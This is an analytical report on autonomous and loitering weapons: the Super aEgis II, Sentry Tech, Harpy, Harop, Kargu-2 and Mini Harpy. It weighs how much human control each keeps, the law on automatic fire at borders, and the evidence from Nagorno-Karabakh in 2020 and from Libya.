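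The history of the Super aEgis II is clearer. DODAAM, another South Korean company, completed it in 2010. It has a heavier 12.7-millimetre machine gun, and DODAAM says it can detect a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km away at night. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that DODAAM originally designed it to detect, question, warn and shoot people without an operator. Prospective buyers worried that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company gave it three modes.

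DODAAM's gun can operate with a human in, on or out of the loop. The company said every user had chosen to keep a human in the loop, which means an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give a manual command to shoot. SIPRI's appendix gives the number of users as three, and the text names Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where the guns reportedly protect air bases and other important sites.

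That claim about the customers comes from the manufacturer, and a setting can be changed. *Defending the Boundary* (Brehm 2017), a study of the law on such weapons, also cites a report that DODAAM's engineers saw the need for human intervention as "a temporary state". Still, the buyers' reaction suggests that the armed forces considering this gun saw less need for speed than navies did, and more risk of shooting the wrong person. Navies accepted automatic fire because missiles leave so little time to respond.

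The sources also disagree about where South Korea used this gun. Brehm says it was deployed in the DMZ, but SIPRI says it was not. StrategyPage (2011) reported that South Korea was installing the guns in unmanned towers along the DMZ and that operators controlled whether the guns could fire. StrategyPage (2020) mentioned a "system problem" that the military had not explained and speculated that the sensors might have failed to detect anyone.

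The Israeli army uses Sentry Tech, which the company Rafael completed in 2007, along the Gaza border. It also relies on an operator, who according to Brehm must check a target through the weapon's own cameras before firing. She quotes a report that the eventual aim was a "closed-loop" system with no human involved. But she found that, as of May 2017, none of the sentry guns in use was attacking people without direct human intervention.

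### Is automatic fire lawful if nobody should be there?

The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, and forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. SIPRI's report summarises a debate in which one side argues that a sentry gun can make neither judgement, so using it in a fully automatic mode is always unlawful.

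The other side replies that these duties fall on the people using the gun. If commanders can reasonably assume that an area contains no civilians, and force would be proportionate there, the gun doesn't have to tell civilians from combatants. The standard example is the DMZ, which Velez-Green argues is so heavily fortified that anyone who enters the gun's range is presumably a combatant. He adds that most refugees from the North travel through China instead. He accepts that the same assumption would be indefensible on the US-Mexico border.

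His description oversimplifies the DMZ. His point about "most refugees" doesn't cover all of them, and the sensors in the 2007 trial were supposed to detect refugees. A South Korean farming village, Daeseong-dong, is also inside the zone. Commanders could keep automatic guns well away from the village, but they couldn't rule out a civilian fleeing from the North.

Even in an area with no civilians, the gun may encounter people who are trying to surrender. In 2012 a North Korean soldier crossed the DMZ undetected and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to defect. The assumption that everyone in the zone was a combatant would have been correct in his case, but a gun that acted on it might have killed him as he tried to give himself up. The legal case for automatic fire therefore depends partly on how reliably the gun recognises surrender, and a posed test in front of photographers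 is weak evidence of that.

Brehm adds that the law of armed conflict may be the wrong standard for much of what happens at a border. When guards stop a smuggler or a refugee, human rights law normally governs their use of force, and it requires them to judge the threat from that particular person. She concludes that this leaves extremely little room for a gun that fires at anyone in a category, and that a person must be actively involved each time force is used outside hostilities. During hostilities she sees more room for autonomous weapons, provided people keep control of each attack and limit its area and duration. The two Koreas have an armistice but no peace treaty, so which rules apply to someone crossing alone at night is open to dispute.

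Velez-Green's strongest argument is military. Waves of attackers could overwhelm operators who each have to approve shots from several guns, and a sniper could escape during even a short wait for approval. He thinks guns able to fire by themselves would therefore deter North Korea from attacking. Operators could shut down a gun that picked the wrong target, though he concedes this might come too late to save the first victims.

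This supports automatic fire in a large assault much better than in an ordinary crossing. At the Commerce Ministry's night-time range of about 1 km, someone running at 4 metres per second would take about four minutes to reach the gun. Hills and trees would shorten the warning, but an operator would often still have time to look at the screen and speak to the person. An automatic gun could also start the kind of incident the zone is supposed to prevent. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP, 2026) notes that separating two armies reduces the risk that an unplanned shot will harm the other side. In peacetime, that risk and the chance of killing a defector outweigh the few seconds that automatic fire would save.

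## How do Harpy and Harop find targets, and what happened in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020?

The Harpy, built by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), was one of the first loitering munitions, which are weapons that fly out to search for a target. IAI built it for the suppression of enemy air defences (SEAD), which means destroying or silencing an opponent's radars and anti-aircraft missiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace the idea of loitering munitions to the 1982 war in Lebanon, where Israel had great success against air defences with decoy drones and anti-radiation missiles.

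An anti-radiation missile flies for only a short time, so a radar crew can often escape it by switching the radar off. A Harpy can stay in the air longer and attack if the crew switches the radar back on.

### A Harpy mission

Before launch, people choose the area in which the Harpy may attack and the types of radar it should search for. They don't need to know where any radar is. IAI advertises that the Harpy needs no "prior intelligence on the target's location". The drone launches from a canister on a truck or ship and flies to the area by satellite navigation or along a programmed route.

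There it switches on a seeker that detects radio emissions, and its software compares them with the frequency bands that people specified. It ranks any matches, moves on to a secondary target if it can't find a preferred one, and then dives at the target. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy can break off its attack and go back to circling, according to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023). If it never finds a target, it destroys itself.

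The Harpy's seeker can detect when a certain kind of radar is transmitting, but the drone has no camera, so it can't detect a bus parked beside the radar or a hospital across the road. Someone has to judge the risk to people nearby before launch, and the information they use gets older as the drone circles.

A radar is still much easier to recognise than a soldier, because civilians rarely operate anything that transmits like an air defence radar. But the law requires attackers to verify their targets. Sari (2026) argues in a working paper that this duty applies to the actual object selected for attack, so people cannot fully meet it when they activate an autonomous weapon. On that view, the Harpy does part of the checking, and it can check only a radio signal.

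### What a Harop operator can do

IAI's later Harop has daylight and thermal cameras and a two-way data link. It flies by itself to a holding area. An operator then directs it towards a possible target, studies the video and chooses what to attack. The Harop tracks that object and dives, but the operator can call off the attack until a few seconds before impact and try again with the same drone. The operator would see the bus if the picture were clear and the link held.

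The Harop can also attack radars without this help. CNAS's *Autonomous weapons and the new laws of war* describes a mode in which the drone follows a radar signal to its source and destroys the radar, along with any operators nearby. Buyers don't have to use that mode.

SIPRI's 2017 survey found only four weapons of this kind in service that could find, track and attack targets by themselves after launch, all of them Israeli.

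| Weapon | Loitering time | Development complete | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy | 2 hours | 1994 or earlier | 6 |
| Harop | 6 hours | 2005 | 5 |
| Orbiter 1K | 3 hours | 2016 | 1 |
| Harpy NG | 9 hours | 2016 | 1 |

The original Harpy always attacked autonomously, while the Harop, the Harpy NG and the Orbiter 1K also had a mode with a human in the loop. Boulanin and Verbruggen thought that armed forces used the autonomous mode only to suppress enemy air defences. That makes sense for the Harop and the Harpy NG, but less sense for the Orbiter 1K, a much smaller drone that the Israeli company Aeronautics advertises for use against people and unarmoured vehicles. An early trade report said the Orbiter 1K could scan an area, detect a target and destroy it independently.

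### Why other countries cancelled theirs

The United States, Britain and Germany also worked on loitering weapons that could attack autonomously. SIPRI lists five cancelled projects: the American Tacit Rainbow (1991), LOCAAS (2007) and NLOS-LS (2011), the German Taifun (2006), and BLADE, a British project with Israeli and American involvement. Their failure left Israel to dominate the market.

Boulanin and Verbruggen blame cost, technical problems and, as "a key reason", controversy over letting weapons choose targets. Their evidence that the controversy mattered is thin. They report that the US Air Force was reluctant to have a weapon it could not always control, but give no similar evidence for Britain or Germany. Later in the report, they say only that autonomy was "partly" why some projects ended. Unease about autonomy probably hurt the American projects, but it is unclear how much it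 mattered elsewhere.

### What loitering munitions hit in Nagorno-Karabakh

Nagorno-Karabakh is a region inside Azerbaijan's recognised borders that had a mostly Armenian population. Armenian forces had held it and neighbouring districts since a war that ended in 1994. During four days of fighting in April 2016, Azerbaijan used Harops to hit six targets, including artillery, air defences and a bus carrying Armenian volunteers. Drone Wars UK's *The use of drones in the ongoing Nagorno-Karabakh conflict* calls this the first combat use of loitering munitions in a conflict between states.

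Azerbaijan began a much larger offensive on 27 September 2020, and a truce brokered by Russia ended the war on 10 November. Bode and Watts estimate from SIPRI's arms transfers database that Azerbaijan had about 50 Harops, 80 Orbiter 1Ks and 100 SkyStrikers. The SkyStriker, made by the Israeli company Elbit Systems, weighs 35 kg and can stay in the air for one to two hours. Elbit says an operator can abort its attack until two seconds before impact.

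The best-documented successes are Harop strikes on the S-300, a long-range anti-aircraft missile system. A video from October 2020 appears to show a Harop destroying an S-300 radar. RUSI's *The Democratisation of Precision Strike in the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict* reports that the Harop played a part in a strike on an S-300 site at Shuskakend. President Ilham Aliyev of Azerbaijan claimed that his country had destroyed seven launchers, two guidance stations and one radar, though CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh* cautions that he may have exaggerated.

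There is less evidence about the other two weapons. Footage links an Orbiter 1K to a strike on an Armenian artillery position. Some reports say that SkyStrikers hit moving armoured vehicles, but the firmest evidence is three that crashed and were captured, which proves only that Azerbaijan flew them.

Most of the recorded drone strikes came from the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, an aircraft that a crew flies remotely and that fires small guided munitions. Mitzer and Oliemans, who tally equipment losses from photographs and videos, credit TB2s with destroying 567 ground targets and loitering munitions with 74, about 12% of the combined total. The true share for loitering munitions may be higher, because a TB2 can film the result of its strike while a loitering munition's camera is destroyed on impact. The tally also counts each target equally, whether it is a truck or an S-300 radar.

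Artillery is harder to compare. TB2s found targets for guns and rocket launchers, so many successful artillery strikes depended on a drone as well.

### Did drones decide the war?

Mitzer and Oliemans consider it well established that TB2s and loitering munitions enabled Azerbaijan's victory. A front line that had barely moved since 1994 collapsed in 44 days. Most of Armenia's air defences were old Soviet systems that could not reach a TB2 at its usual height. RUSI describes how Azerbaijan used drones and long-range fire to hit command posts, supplies and reinforcements far behind the front. Armenian troops fought well at close quarters but weakened as help failed to reach them.

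In *The 2020 Nagorno Karabakh War*, Chris Whelan, a British air force officer, credits coordination more than the drones themselves for Azerbaijan's success. He writes that Azerbaijan turned old An-2 biplanes into unmanned decoys. When Armenian crews switched on their radars to engage the decoys, they revealed their positions, and Azerbaijan attacked them with drones, aircraft or artillery. Turkish jamming equipment reportedly helped blind the radars. Turkish F-16s stationed in Azerbaijan may have discouraged Armenia from using its new fighters, which could have shot down the drones. Armenia's air defence units also could not share what they detected, so Azerbaijan could attack them one at a time.

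Other evidence supports Whelan. In Libya, air defences similar to Armenia's had shot down many TB2s. CSIS reports that a Russian-supplied jamming system disrupted Azerbaijan's drones, but only for four days. The ground war was also hard. Hecht notes in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War* (2022) that Azerbaijan admitted to at least 2,900 dead and flew about 600 sorties with crewed aircraft.

This explains why the drones survived, but it doesn't show that they had little effect. The artillery that Whelan credits relied on drones to find many of its targets. Azerbaijan probably could not have won so quickly without drones, but they would have achieved much less against defences that worked together.

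### Did any of these weapons attack on their own?

In April 2016, Azerbaijan reportedly used the Harop with a human in the loop. SIPRI's source for this is an Azerbaijani defence website, but the targets support it. They included a bus, which doesn't emit radar signals, so the Harop's anti-radar mode could not have found it.

If any attacks in the 2020 war were autonomous, they were most likely the strikes on radars. The analyst Joël Postma, whom Bode and Watts quote, writes that Harops picked up signals from air defence systems that were tracking the An-2 decoys, then dived into those systems. In the quoted passage, he does not say whether an operator watched the video, approved the attack or could have stopped it. IAI calls the Harop a human-in-the-loop weapon. Bode and Watts conclude that it may be able to strike without human assessment, but that it is uncertain how much control people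 had over it in 2020. They cite no confirmed autonomous attack from the war.

The TB2 strikes are better documented, but they aren't evidence of autonomous targeting because the TB2 is a remotely piloted aircraft. Commentators who call the war a turning point for autonomous weapons rely mainly on the capabilities of a few of the weapons.

### What Bode and Watts found in 24 loitering munitions

Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states had acquired by April 2023. The catalogue covers weapons from the main producing countries, weapons used in combat and several projects that never entered service. For each one, they recorded the range, endurance, sensors, warhead and intended targets, what the weapon could do by itself and what its operator had to do. They preferred material from manufacturers and defence ministries, and added press reports and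 social media.

They classed three of the weapons, including the Harpy and Harop, as mainly anti-radar, and the rest as mainly for use against either armoured vehicles or people. Their table gives totals of eight weapons for use against armoured vehicles and 13 for use against people, but it lists nine and 12.

| Feature | Weapons, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Some automated or autonomous navigation | 24 |
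| Can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people | 14 |
| Advertised or described as having target or object recognition software | At least 8 |
| References found to the use of AI | 2 (Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's Kargu-2) |

Makers advertised most of the 24 loitering munitions as needing a human in the loop, and most let the operator abort an attack. Bode and Watts nevertheless conclude, as they did for air defence systems, that automation has already reduced human control. Operators can launch some of these weapons without knowing where or when the weapons will strike, and an operator controlling several at once may have too little time to assess each target. The Polish company WB Group, for example, claims that one person can control ten of its Warmate drones. Bode and Watts want a treaty that would require direct human assessment of specific targets, ban machine learning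 in targeting, and prohibit autonomous attacks on people.

Watts and Bode's *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* has better evidence on what the weapons can do than on how much control people have lost. Watts and Bode acknowledge that they can't tell whether armed forces have used the autonomous features they list. Their point about not knowing where a weapon will strike applies fully to the Harpy, but much less to a weapon whose operator picks the target on a screen. That operator has more control than anyone has over a Harpy after launch, and often a better view than an artillery crew firing at map coordinates. The concern about operators' workload is more persuasive, but brochures can't show how operators cope in combat.

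### The disputed Kargu-2 attack in Libya

The most famous supposed case of an autonomous attack on people comes from one paragraph in a UN report of more than 500 pages. In March 2021, a panel of experts wrote that drones had "hunted down" forces loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar as they retreated a year earlier. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a 7 kg quadcopter, among "lethal autonomous weapons systems" programmed to attack without a data link to an operator.

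The paragraph doesn't specify whether the Kargu-2 was in an autonomous mode during the attack or whether it killed anyone. WRVO (2021) reported that Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations questioned whether it had caused casualties and asked why the story had drawn so much attention.

STM, the Turkish manufacturer, denied that the Kargu-2 could select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button, but the company had previously advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". Bode and Watts think that STM probably changed its language after the UN report without changing the technology. Like Samsung's denials about the SGR-A1, STM's denials don't settle whether the weapon could attack without an operator.

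### Finding targets that emit no signal

Software can recognise a radar by its transmissions, but it has to recognise a tank or truck by its appearance, which changes with the angle, the weather and any camouflage. Machine learning could make this easier, because engineers can train the software on many images instead of relying on a few stored signatures. Before the dispute over Libya, STM advertised the Kargu-2 as using "deep learning algorithms" and showed it detecting a parked pick-up truck.

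The political scientist Michael Horowitz, whom Bode and Watts quote, notes that the "autonomy" claimed for these drones often consists of steering towards a target that a person has already identified. The American Switchblade, which Ukraine has used against Russia, can keep following a moving target after its operator has marked it. An official at its maker, AeroVironment, claimed in early 2023 that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today", referring to what the company could build rather than how Ukraine was using the drone.

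The Harop has since appeared in another war. In May 2025, Pakistan's military said it had shot down 25 Harops launched by India, while India said it had attacked Pakistani air defence radars. Neither statement established whether operators had approved the individual attacks.

IAI still advertises the Harpy as autonomous. The company's brochure *Harpy*, marked October 2025, calls it a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system" and claims "unmatched mission success in combat", but names no battles.

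The smaller Mini Harpy weighs 50 kg, can fly for an hour and combines the Harpy's radar seeker with cameras like the Harop's. IAI's *Mini Harpy*, a brochure marked September 2025, advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types", including targets that emit no signal. Switching off a radar might therefore no longer protect its crew, because the drone could continue its attack by camera.

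In the same brochure, IAI promises a "Man in the Loop" to avoid collateral damage. The Mini Harpy may have separate automatic and supervised modes, or it may search automatically and then wait for approval. IAI doesn't specify which, or how the software distinguishes military trucks from civilian ones.
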